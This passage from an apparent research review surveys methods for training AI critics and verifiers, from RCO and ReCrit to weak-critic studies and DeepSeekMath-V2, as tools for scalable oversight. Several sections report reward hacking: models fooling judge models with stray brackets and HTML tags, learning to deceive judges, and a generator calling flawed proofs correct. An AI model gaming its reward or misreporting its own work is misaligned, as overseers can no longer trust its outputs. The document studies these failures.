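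The math and code results are useful evidence about judge-based rewards because the answers can be checked without the judge. RCO's training reward came only from the judge's preferences, but the number of correct answers still rose. RCO clearly beat revision without a critique. It also beat the untrained version of the same critic, a comparison that Kim and colleagues don't report for TAIScore.

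GPT-4's comparisons did not reflect some of the differences between critics. On math tasks, the RCO critic and the untrained 70B critic tied at 76.2% in these comparisons, but the 70B critic led by about five points in accuracy on both math benchmarks. Some of the improvement may also come from critics leaking answers, since some of the generators were weak Llama-2 models and a Llama-3 critic could often have solved the problem for them.

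Human evaluators compared critiques of 200 answers, and also the revisions that Llama-2-7B wrote using them. They preferred the RCO critic's critiques to those of the critic trained on preferred critiques by 38% to 29.5%, and the resulting revisions by a much wider margin, 47.5% to 27%. Against the 70B critic, RCO's lead was larger for critiques (66% to 15.5%) than for revisions (43% to 23.5%). People's preferences between critiques are therefore a poor guide to how much the critiques will help, which supports rewarding critics for their effect on the revision.

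Yu and colleagues also report that larger generators gained more from critiques. For Llama-3-70B, which was not used to train the critics, revisions made with RCO critiques were better than revisions made without a critique. Revisions made with critiques from the critics trained on preferred critiques were worse than those made without one.

### ReCrit: training the model that receives the critique

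If good advice fails because the generator can't use it properly, another option is to train the generator. ReCrit, Xu and colleagues' May 2026 method for science questions, does this without a trained critic. After its first answer, the model receives a template that challenges the answer, asks for verification or expresses support. The template has no scientific content and is chosen at random during training, so its tone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

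The reward is 1 when a wrong answer becomes right, 0.6 when a right answer stays right, −0.1 when a wrong answer stays wrong and −1 when a right answer becomes wrong. A model could therefore earn more by answering wrongly at first and then correcting itself. Xu and colleagues reduce this incentive by applying the training mainly to the second response.

Average accuracy after feedback on three science benchmarks rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 45.40% to 55.59% for one with 9 billion. Part of the gain comes from a separately trained model that reads the exchange and picks the final answer. Without it, the 9B model reached 53.00%. Adding it increased the share of questions where a wrong answer was corrected from 8.1% to 13.5%, but also increased the share where a correct answer became wrong from 1.7% to 4.6%.

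ReCrit teaches a model when to stand by its answer, which is only part of using criticism well. A model that handles "Are you sure?" correctly may still be unable to restructure a story around a critic's suggestions. Computing the reward also requires knowing whether each answer is right. Xu and colleagues say that extending the method to open-ended tasks would need stronger judges, so ReCrit doesn't remove the problem that TAIScore is meant to solve.

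### Human labels behind the judge

With TAIScore and RCO, no human writes example critiques or scores the critic's output during training. Whether they count as "without human labels" in the strictest sense depends on how the judge was trained.

Human preferences reach the RCO critic indirectly, because RCO's judge learned partly from human labels. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the developers trained the series' reward model on preference pairs from "both human and automated labeling processes", and then used it to train the models.

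The record is less clear for TAIScore. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on problems from coding, math, science and other areas, with techniques similar to those used for o3. The description mentions no human preference labels but doesn't rule them out. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* adds that the training aimed to align the models with the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Human judgment about good answers could therefore have entered through written rules, even if nobody ranked answers for this model.

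Yu and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by training Llama-3-8B critics with several other judges, including GPT-4o and the untrained critic itself. All but the least accurate judge produced critics of similar quality, with preference scores between 82% and 84%. A critic can apparently learn from its own preferences about as well as from a stronger model's. The method therefore doesn't need an outside judge, but it still depends on any human labels used to train the starting model.

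Kim and colleagues compared their judge with Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks, each with four critiques and revisions. The two judges shared a top choice on 89.5% of tasks and agreed on 77.9% of the pairs that neither scored as a tie. Ties raise the first figure, because each judge could have several top choices. Agreement can't reveal biases that both models share. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) found that models trained on rewards from judge models can learn to deceive gpt-oss-120b and other judges into giving high scores to bad answers.

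The benchmark scores in the TAIScore experiments also come from models, though not from the judge that supplied the reward. GPT-4o-mini scored HelloBench and GPT-4.1-mini scored the research reports. Wu and colleagues found that their method agreed with human preferences 79% to 87% of the time on 300 WritingBench tasks, depending on the judge model. In *Writer-R1* (2026), four judge models and four human experts scored WritingBench answers, and some rankings changed with the evaluator. Given this much disagreement, a half-point difference on the benchmark is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

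Human readers confirmed the ranking of the main methods. Kim and colleagues had three university students compare answers to 50 WritingBench tasks without knowing which system wrote them. By majority vote, the students preferred the generator trained with the static TAIScore critic to the original generator by 42 tasks to 3, and to the generator trained with the 120B critic by 35 to 7. They preferred the generator trained in turn with its critic to the one trained with the static critic by 36 to 5. The last two margins are wide for systems less than a point apart on WritingBench, and the votes make it unlikely that only judge models would see the gains. The students saw only finished answers, so their votes don't measure whether the critiques were accurate.

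## Small critics advising larger generators

Scalable oversight requires critics that can help generators more capable than themselves. The evidence so far is mixed. CTRL's critic helped GPT-4o on hard programming problems but not on easier ones. Two studies from 2026 suggest that a small critic is often enough, but an experiment that Xie and colleagues ran before training CTRL seems to suggest the opposite.

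### Pointing out a fault without solving the task

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that giving advice demands less of a weak model than other kinds of supervision do. A weak model that supplies training answers for a strong model has to attempt the whole task, and one that grades the strong model's answers has to decide whether each is right. A critic can point out a missing case or an unchecked condition and leave the solution to the generator. For example, someone who can't program could still ask what a program that computes medians does with a list of even length.

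Jin and colleagues add the condition that the advice must not mislead, which may be hard for a critic that can't follow the answer. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to math, knowledge and reasoning questions. The stronger the generator, the more of its wrong answers the other models approved. Models that were better at solving the problems also tended to be better judges, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. *TraceForge* (2026) reports a similar failure in training. A critic smaller than its generator was supposed to tell genuine reasoning from the generator's imitations, but it learned shortcuts and gave the generator nothing to learn from.

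A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will object to some right ones, and generators often change those answers in response. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested chemistry models by telling them that their answers were wrong, whether or not this was true. The models abandoned 22% to 32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a critic advising a model that is right half the time would have to object to wrong answers about four or five times as often as to right ones to keep accuracy from falling.

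*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found the same asymmetry when models saw their peers' answers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6%. The share of wrong answers that models corrected rose less when the peers were unanimously right, from 32.7% to 51.5%. One explanation in the paper is that agreement among peers gives a model little evidence it can use to solve the problem. A critique that gives sound reasons could do better.

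### A 3.8B critic for a 14B generator

Jin and colleagues first tested frozen generators with small critics that had no special training. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticized the answers of Phi-4, with 14 billion, and Phi-4 then revised them. The two benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

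To test how much critique quality mattered, the team also reused one critique per problem, giving it to the generator with every first answer. Where such cases existed, a "good" critique was one that had previously led the generator to fix a wrong answer, and a "bad" critique was one that had led it to change a right answer to a wrong one. A third condition used a critique picked at random. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

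| Revision with | GPQA pass@1 | GPQA pass@4 | GPQA pass@16 | IFEval pass@1 | IFEval pass@4 | IFEval pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 50.51 | 74.75 | 83.84 | 61.61 | 72.33 | 77.82 |
| A critique of each answer | 51.99 | 77.27 | 90.40 | 72.11 | 84.64 | 90.76 |
| One good critique | 51.52 | 80.30 | 92.42 | 73.81 | 85.98 | 90.94 |
| One random critique | 51.99 | 72.22 | 87.37 | 71.29 | 83.01 | 88.54 |
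| One bad critique | 51.52 | 68.18 | 83.33 | 68.29 | 81.58 | 87.99 |

The critic helped a lot on IFEval but raised pass@1 on GPQA by only 1.5 points, or about three questions out of 198. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B advised Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from the AIME math competition, with both models reasoning at length before answering. Pass@1 rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, a gain of two problems that could easily be due to chance. The critic was clearly the weaker model, solving only 40% of the problems on its own.

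Good critiques led to better results than bad ones, as expected, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. Choosing the good critiques required the answer key, so nobody could choose them this way in practice. Giving the generator the same critique every time also makes its revisions more alike, which lowers pass@k even if the critique is sound. This may partly explain why random critiques did worse than critiques written for each answer.

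Even the bad critiques raised pass@1 on IFEval by 6.7 points over the first answers, nearly two thirds of the gain from ordinary critiques. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving the generator a second chance to read the instructions. The comparison doesn't include revision without a critique, which would show whether this is true. Another reason to include that baseline is that *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that stronger models often reached the right revision even after irrelevant feedback, apparently by solving the problem again.

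### Three model calls against one

Jin and colleagues compare the same number of final answers with and without critiques, but each revised answer takes two calls to the generator and one to the critic. A fairer comparison would be between *k* revised answers and at least 2*k* fresh ones, since 2*k* matches the number of generator calls without counting calls to the smaller critic.

| Benchmark | 4 revised answers | 8 fresh answers | 8 revised answers | 16 fresh answers |
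|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 77.27 | 81.31 | 86.36 | 83.84 |
| IFEval | 84.64 | 75.53 | 88.05 | 77.82 |
| AIME | 81.67 | 83.33 | 85.00 | 86.67 |

The benefit on IFEval survives this comparison easily. On AIME, fresh answers did slightly better, and on GPQA the result depends on the budget.

Pass@k is also a questionable measure for multiple-choice questions. With four options, sixteen blind guesses include the right one 99% of the time. Any advice that makes a generator change its answer more often, even bad advice, can therefore raise pass@16. The rise from 83.84% to 90.40% on GPQA is weak evidence that the critic's feedback was scientifically sound, especially since pass@1 barely changed.

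### Training the advice into the generator

In their second step, Jin and colleagues train the generator to give the improved answers without a critic. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses the phrase "compiles away" for the purpose of such training, which is to remove the need for feedback. The method, on-policy critique distillation, uses two copies of the generator. The teacher is a frozen copy with the critique in its prompt. The student sees only the problem and is trained to make its predictions more like the teacher's.

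Both copies predict each next word of the same answer, which the generator wrote before it saw any critique. For a problem *x*, a critique *f* and an answer *y*, training minimizes

Σ KL( *P*(next word | *x*, *y* so far) ‖ *T*(next word | *x*, *f*, *y* so far) ),

where the sum runs over the words of the answer, *P* gives the student's probabilities and *T* the teacher's. KL divergence is zero where the two agree. Suppose the student has reached the line of the median program that returns the result. It gives an 80% chance to returning one middle item and 20% to averaging two. The teacher, which has the critique, gives 30% and 70%. The divergence at that point is about 0.53, so training pushes the student towards averaging. At words where the critique makes no difference, training leaves the student alone.

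Kara and Ersoy (2026) found in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* that distilling critiques that follow the solver's own steps outperformed distilling a reference solution by 5.27 points. A reference solution takes a different route and uses different words, so training on it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right.

Weak critics are often wrong, so Jin and colleagues filter their critiques. The generator uses each critique to revise its answer, and they keep the critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique also passes a check for relevance and usefulness. Checking the revision requires an answer key or an equivalent test, so the method doesn't meet the strictest meaning of "without human labels", and it doesn't show that weak critics can supervise a task for which nobody has the answers. With an answer key, one could also train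 the generator on its own correct answers or reward it directly for correct ones. The training results don't compare the method with these alternatives, so they don't show what the critiques added.

For instruction following, the team trained Phi-4 on 2,500 examples, with a lightly fine-tuned Phi-4-mini as the critic. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74% and ended at 68.69%. This gain is about two thirds of what the critic had achieved with the frozen generator, but it no longer requires a critique and a revision.

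The science results are much weaker. Qwen3-4B learned from critiques by Qwen3-1.7B on 129 GPQA questions and was tested on 121 others. Average accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67% after the sixth pass through the data, then fell to 39.26% by the tenth, a final gain of about one question. Jin and colleagues report the peak, but they found it by checking accuracy on the test questions after every pass, which favors lucky fluctuations. They suggest that weak critiques provide a noisier signal when a problem needs several exact reasoning steps.

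### Changing the critic's size alone

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave the generator's two jobs, answering and revising, to separate models. One model wrote the first answer, a second criticized it and a third revised it. They varied the size of one model at a time from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and kept the other two at 32 billion. All three were Qwen3 models used without further training.

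The middle columns of the table show the difference between the best and worst scores as each model's size changed. The last column shows how much a 0.6B critic raised scores compared with revision without a critique, averaged once over the six generator sizes and once over the six reviser sizes. GPT-4 rated the story sentences, and the other scores are percentages.

| Task | Range, generator | Range, critic | Range, reviser | Gain from a 0.6B critic |
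|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.00 | 9.00 | 32.00 | 9.67 and 10.34 |
| Summarizing news | 10.00 | 8.00 | 23.40 | 4.56 and 5.21 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.65 | 3.89 | 13.39 | 7.97 and 7.86 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.00 | 4.00 | 50.00 | 9.03 and 11.06 |
| Missing story sentences | 2.79 | 0.56 | 5.61 | 3.71 and 4.01 |

The critic's size mattered least on every task, and the same pattern held for Google's Gemma 3 models. Gains still varied by eight or nine points with critic size on meetings and summaries. These results are better evidence for small critics than those of Jin and colleagues because they include a comparison with revision without a critique. But the gains are averages over weak and strong models, so they don't show how much the 0.6B critic helped when a 32B model both wrote and revised the answer.

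To find out why size mattered so little, Yang and colleagues graded samples of critiques from the 0.6B and 32B critics by hand. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the small critic's critiques and 70% of the large one's were free of misleading advice. The large critic's main advantage was that it found more errors. In one schedule, a meeting with Ronald lasted 60 minutes instead of the required 75, and a meeting with Nancy began before she was available. The 0.6B critic identified only the first error, while the 32B critic identified both. The reviser often failed to use the extra information.

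A weak reviser hurt results more than a weak critic did. In 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser size, the revised answers were worse than the originals. Yang and colleagues examined 50 answers that the 0.6B reviser had made worse. In 41, the critique wasn't misleading, but the reviser changed parts that were already right. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the 32B reviser ignored. The 32B reviser did better in all 50 cases, so we can't tell from this sample how often bad advice misleads it too.

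Some features of the experiment favored small critics. Yang and colleagues left out the harder meeting and puzzle problems because even their largest model struggled with them. Every prompt included a worked example, which showed the critic what to look for. In the example for speeding up programs, the critique mistakenly faults the draft for a slow step that the draft had already removed from the original program. Critics still produced some of their largest gains on this task, which suggests that general advice about speed may have been enough. Each output also had a limit of 700 tokens, so a critique gave the models extra room to work through a problem.

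Other experiments give less support to small critics or generic critiques. In *Prompt Codebooks* (2026), a method for refining the instructions in a prompt, replacing an 8B critic with a 3B one lowered performance by 9.52 points. *CritICL* (2026) found that critiques of small models' mistakes can help a larger model answer new questions, but generic critiques helped less than ones matched to the likely mistake.

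### The test before CTRL's training

Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues paired critics and generators of three sizes on CodeContests. All were Qwen2.5-Coder models without further training, and the critics could see the results of running the program. The table shows the relative change in the number of problems solved after one revision.

| Generator | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
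|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that critics less capable than their generators typically make results worse, and they chose a 32B critic for CTRL partly for this reason. Only three of the nine combinations pair a critic with a larger generator, and of those, one made results worse, one made no difference and one improved results considerably.

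These percentages probably reflect very few problems. The percentages are consistent with generators that initially solved 9, 11 and 10 problems, in which case the 9% loss is one problem and the 30% gain is three. The result for the 32B pair is more reliable because the later comparison over five runs found nearly the same relative gain.

The 7B critic's results still count against the argument that giving advice is easy. The critic was given test results that showed whether the program worked and often which input made it fail, so it didn't have to find the fault, but it still failed to help any of the three generators. Explaining how to fix a competition program apparently requires considerable programming skill, even with test results available.

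### What could reconcile the findings

The strength of the revising model matters in both studies of size. In the CodeContests test, the 7B generator did worse on average after revision, while the 32B generator did much better. Even the 32B critic couldn't help the 7B generator, which matches what Yang and colleagues found with weak revisers. A strong generator can turn a vague hint into a full solution, and it may also ignore some bad advice.

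The tasks also differ in how much a critic must know to find a fault. A critic can tell that a meeting is too short by comparing two numbers, and the fix is then almost obvious. The same is true of many instructions in IFEval. In a GPQA question or a competition program, finding or explaining the fault can take much of the knowledge needed for the solution. This would explain why Phi-4-mini helped much more on IFEval than on GPQA. But people most need help overseeing tasks like GPQA questions and competition programs.

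Critic size may also seem to matter little because none of the available critics helps much. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was no more helpful than Qwen2.5-7B for filtering strong generators' answers, because neither improved the results much. This explanation doesn't fit the tasks of Yang and colleagues, where revision with a critique improved results more than revision without one, but it remains possible for GPQA and AIME.

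A critic's training may matter more than its size. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained 8B models to advise frozen commercial models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The advisor either gives advice before each step or outputs nothing, so it isn't strictly a critic. These are the percentages of tasks completed correctly on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tool use.

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
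|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1 | 54.2 |
| A second copy of the commercial model | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with AdviSD | 67.8 | 63.1 |

The untrained advisor slightly lowered both scores. An advisor of the same size, trained with GRPO and a reward for completing the task, raised them by about four points. AdviSD adds distillation from corrected advice. It selects advice that noticeably changed the advisor's own prediction of what the commercial model would do, along with moments when the advisor wrongly stayed silent. Both trained advisors did better than Gemini advising itself, and the AdviSD advisor also did better than Claude advising itself.

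In the tax experiment by Asawa and colleagues, an untrained advisor also hurt performance, while a trained one improved it. The trained advisor also helped a stronger model it had not advised during training, raising GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 tax cases. On competition math, a trained 7B advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to the advisor having nothing to learn about math that the larger model didn't already know.

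## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof critic used as the reward for training

A critic's score can also be used as the reward for training the generator. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* with a generator that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Their critic, which they call the verifier, reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score.

The critic's mistakes do more harm here because the generator is being trained. If the critic wrongly approves a certain kind of answer, the generator learns to write more answers of that kind, whereas with a fixed generator the mistake affects only the answer being judged. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on grade-school math with rewards from a small judge model (1.5 billion parameters) instead of an answer key.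 The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on the test questions peaked early. The model had begun to add surplus brackets and HTML tags, which earned undeserved high scores from the judge. Penalizing drift from the original model prevented the worst of this.

Proofs need a critic because an answer key can't check them. Many proof problems have no final number to compare with a key, and when there is one, a model can reach it through faulty steps. According to Shao and colleagues, models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and approve proofs with obvious flaws.

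### Matching the experts' scores

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition math. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0.

The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ is the verifier's, the verifier earns

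1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

provided its output has the required format. This is a graded version of the verdict reward in Critique-RL, so it too can reinforce a correct score that rests on an invented fault. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that also gives it 0, but objects to a perfectly sound use of induction, earns the full reward. A generator that followed this advice would rewrite the sound step and leave the real error in place.

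### Checking whether the reported faults exist

To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a second critic, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's analyses. Experts scored a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to match those scores. Under its instructions, an analysis gets 0 if none of the faults it reports are real and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if all the faults are real but the analysis describes something inaccurately or gives a score that doesn't fit them.

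If *m* is the meta-verifier's score, the verifier's new reward is

(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*,

again provided the format is right. The invented complaint about induction now earns 0 instead of 1.

The meta-verifier checks only the faults that an analysis reports, so an analysis that reports none passes even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the first factor penalizes missed faults. If a proof deserves a score of 0.5 because of a minor error that the verifier can't find, the verifier earns a reward of 0.5 for approving the proof and zero for inventing a fault. This reduces false criticism of the generator's proofs but also encourages the verifier to approve proofs with small gaps.

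With the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea against expert judgments in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check university-level proofs, once with a reward for the verdict alone and once with a reward that also covered the explanation. On 94 proofs held back from training, the verdict-only version rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, and the version also rewarded for its explanations rejected 72.1%. Both versions accepted about the same share of valid proofs. Rewarding sound reasons therefore seems to improve verdicts too, although the difference is at most five proofs.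 The meta-verifier's task was also easier than in DeepSeek's work, because it could compare each explanation with an expert's written analysis.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. One likely reason is that its reward had depended only on the proof, so reporting a flaw did not increase the reward. The generator could still improve a proof once the verifier had pointed out the flaws.

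They therefore had the generator follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*.

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and *m* is the rating of the self-assessment, assigned in the same way as before. The table shows the reward when *m* is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
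|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, but an honest account of a worse proof never scores as high as a better proof. The generator therefore has no incentive to write bad proofs that are easy to assess. It gets the highest reward by finding and fixing as many faults as it can before it finishes.

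However, the generator gains from admitting a fault only if it can name a real one. If it can't locate a suspected error, *m* will be 0, and claiming success has the higher expected reward. And when the verifier misses a flaw, the generator earns the full reward for claiming that the proof is correct.

### Labels from repeated checks

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues trained the verifier and the generator in turn. In each round they trained the verifier first, then used its weights as the starting point for the generator. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) measured how a fixed verifier, GPT-4o mini, performed on grade-school math as the generator grew. It missed 12% of the errors from a generator with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion.

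Each new verifier required scores for the latest proofs, and experts took longer to score them as the errors became subtler. At first, Shao and colleagues sped up the work by showing the experts several of the verifier's analyses of each proof. They later automated the scoring, because more analyses make it more likely that at least one identifies a real flaw, and checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it.

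Suppose the verifier analyzes each proof eight times, and the meta-verifier votes five times on every analysis that reports a fault. A majority vote confirms an analysis, and a low label requires two confirmed analyses that give the proof its lowest score. Three invented proofs show the possible outcomes:

| Proof | Scores from eight analyses | Votes that the fault is real | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
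| A | Six 1s, two 0s | 5 of 5 and 4 of 5 | 0 |
| B | Six 1s, two 0.5s | 0 of 5 and 1 of 5 | 1 |
| C | Seven 1s, one 0 | 3 of 5 | None |

Proof A gets 0 although six of the eight analyses approved it, because the other two found a real fault. Proof B gets 1 because both complaints about it were voted down. Proof C has a confirmed fault, but only one analysis found it, so the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert. Counting approvals, as CTRL's critic did on JudgeBench, would not have distinguished A from B.

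This procedure can find flaws that a single analysis usually misses. If each analysis has a 20% chance of catching a flaw, at least two of eight will catch it about half the time, and at least two of 32 will do so 99% of the time. But this assumes the analyses fail independently. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of flaw at all, proofs with that flaw get a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to approve them.

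Repeated checks by one model can all make the same mistake. In an example from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), GPT-5 mini graded a proof 16 times with the official marking scheme and gave it 7 out of 7 every time, while a human grader had given it 1. Without the marking scheme, the same model gave the proof 2.94 on average and identified the missing steps.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human annotation entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they give no figures.

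### Human labels behind the verifier

The system still depends on human judgment. People wrote the contest problems and the scoring rules. Experts scored the first proofs and the first analyses, and they kept scoring proofs until that work was automated. The automatic labels come from models trained on the experts' scores, so they reflect the experts' standards and any errors in those scores. The verifier's reinforcement learning used no human-written critiques, so it meets the weakest definition of "without human labels", but it fails the next weakest because experts graded the verifier's output.

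Other projects have tried to replace expert scores. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a critic for ordinary-language proofs on labels from Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write a grading scheme for each of about 5,000 olympiad problems. A small open model then used these schemes to reward a 4-billion-parameter generator. But the generator had first learned from 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, so it benefited indirectly from DeepSeek's experts.

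### Search and results

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a large search in which the final model both wrote and checked proofs. The model first wrote 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times. It then took the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote one revision for each pair. The search repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for up to 16 rounds. Each round produced 512 revisions, so a full run could require over 8,000 proofs and half a million analyses for a single problem.

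Requiring a unanimous vote makes a flawed proof less likely to be accepted. Kong and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale with their own verifier. Accepting a proof only when all eight checks approved it raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, but lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%.

Mathematical experts graded the best proofs from DeepSeek's search on three competitions:

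| Competition | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12, and the last with minor errors | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. DeepSeek's experts also graded the model on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. It scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

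These grades are the best evidence that the generator learned to write good proofs and not just to exploit the verifier. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and the experts also judged them correct. On the other problems, the model could usually identify the real faults in its proofs.

DeepSeek's own verifier graded two further tests. In the first, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems without search. In the second, the model's proofs of 2024 IMO shortlist problems improved as it revised them up to seven times using its own assessments. The first test is less reliable because only DeepSeek's generator had trained on this verifier's scores and could have learned which errors the verifier misses.

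Qu and colleagues independently evaluated DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO-ProofBench, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro itself. DeepSeek's experts gave it scores that average about 80%, but they graded results from the full search, which Qu and colleagues don't appear to have used.

They tried a version of the search on their own small model, and it raised the score from 40.0% to 54.0% using 17 times as many tokens. A different method, which summarizes several parallel attempts and builds on them, reached 56.9% with 22 times as many tokens. The critique-based search therefore works for a much smaller model but had no clear advantage over combining attempts.

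Shao and colleagues don't report results without the meta-verifier or with a fixed verifier, so it is unclear how much the meta-verifier and the verifier's updates each contributed to the final proofs.

### AI proofs in late 2026

AI systems now prove theorems far beyond olympiad level. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several proof-checking programs. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that such checking is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks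 convincing.

A formal check shows that a theorem is true but doesn't help people understand why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). A month earlier, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have explained that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

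Critics for proofs in ordinary language are still much less reliable than Lean. In July 2026, Kong and colleagues tested 11 models on 888 model-written proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but correctly explained the error in only 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), standard verifiers missed the flaws planted in research-level proofs and reported nonexistent gaps in valid ones, and taking more samples didn't help.

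### Right verdicts for wrong reasons outside mathematics

Lean can't check answers to tasks such as comforting a friend who has lost a job. For these tasks, developers often train a generative reward model to compare two answers, and reward it for choosing the one that people preferred. A correct choice is weak evidence of a sound critique, because guessing is right half the time.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often models choose correctly for poor reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the preferred answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match a human's critique closely enough, so some of these critiques may have made valid points that the human left out.

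Wang and colleagues had models judge the critiques directly, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does. On 49 critiques they had labeled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, the figures rose to 92% and 86%. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, neither model was trained for this task, and faults in a proof may be easier to confirm than faults in a comforting message.

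Their reward is 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a correct one, plus a bonus if the critique's main points match those of the human critique. Most preference data has no human critiques, so another model learns to predict the bonus for that data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use human critiques to learn what a good critique should cover. From 12,000 of them, a model learns to write a checklist for each pair of answers. A second model compares the critique with the checklist and counts the points that match (*m*), are missing (*u*) or are misstated (*e*). The bonus is proportional to

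2*m* ÷ (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*).

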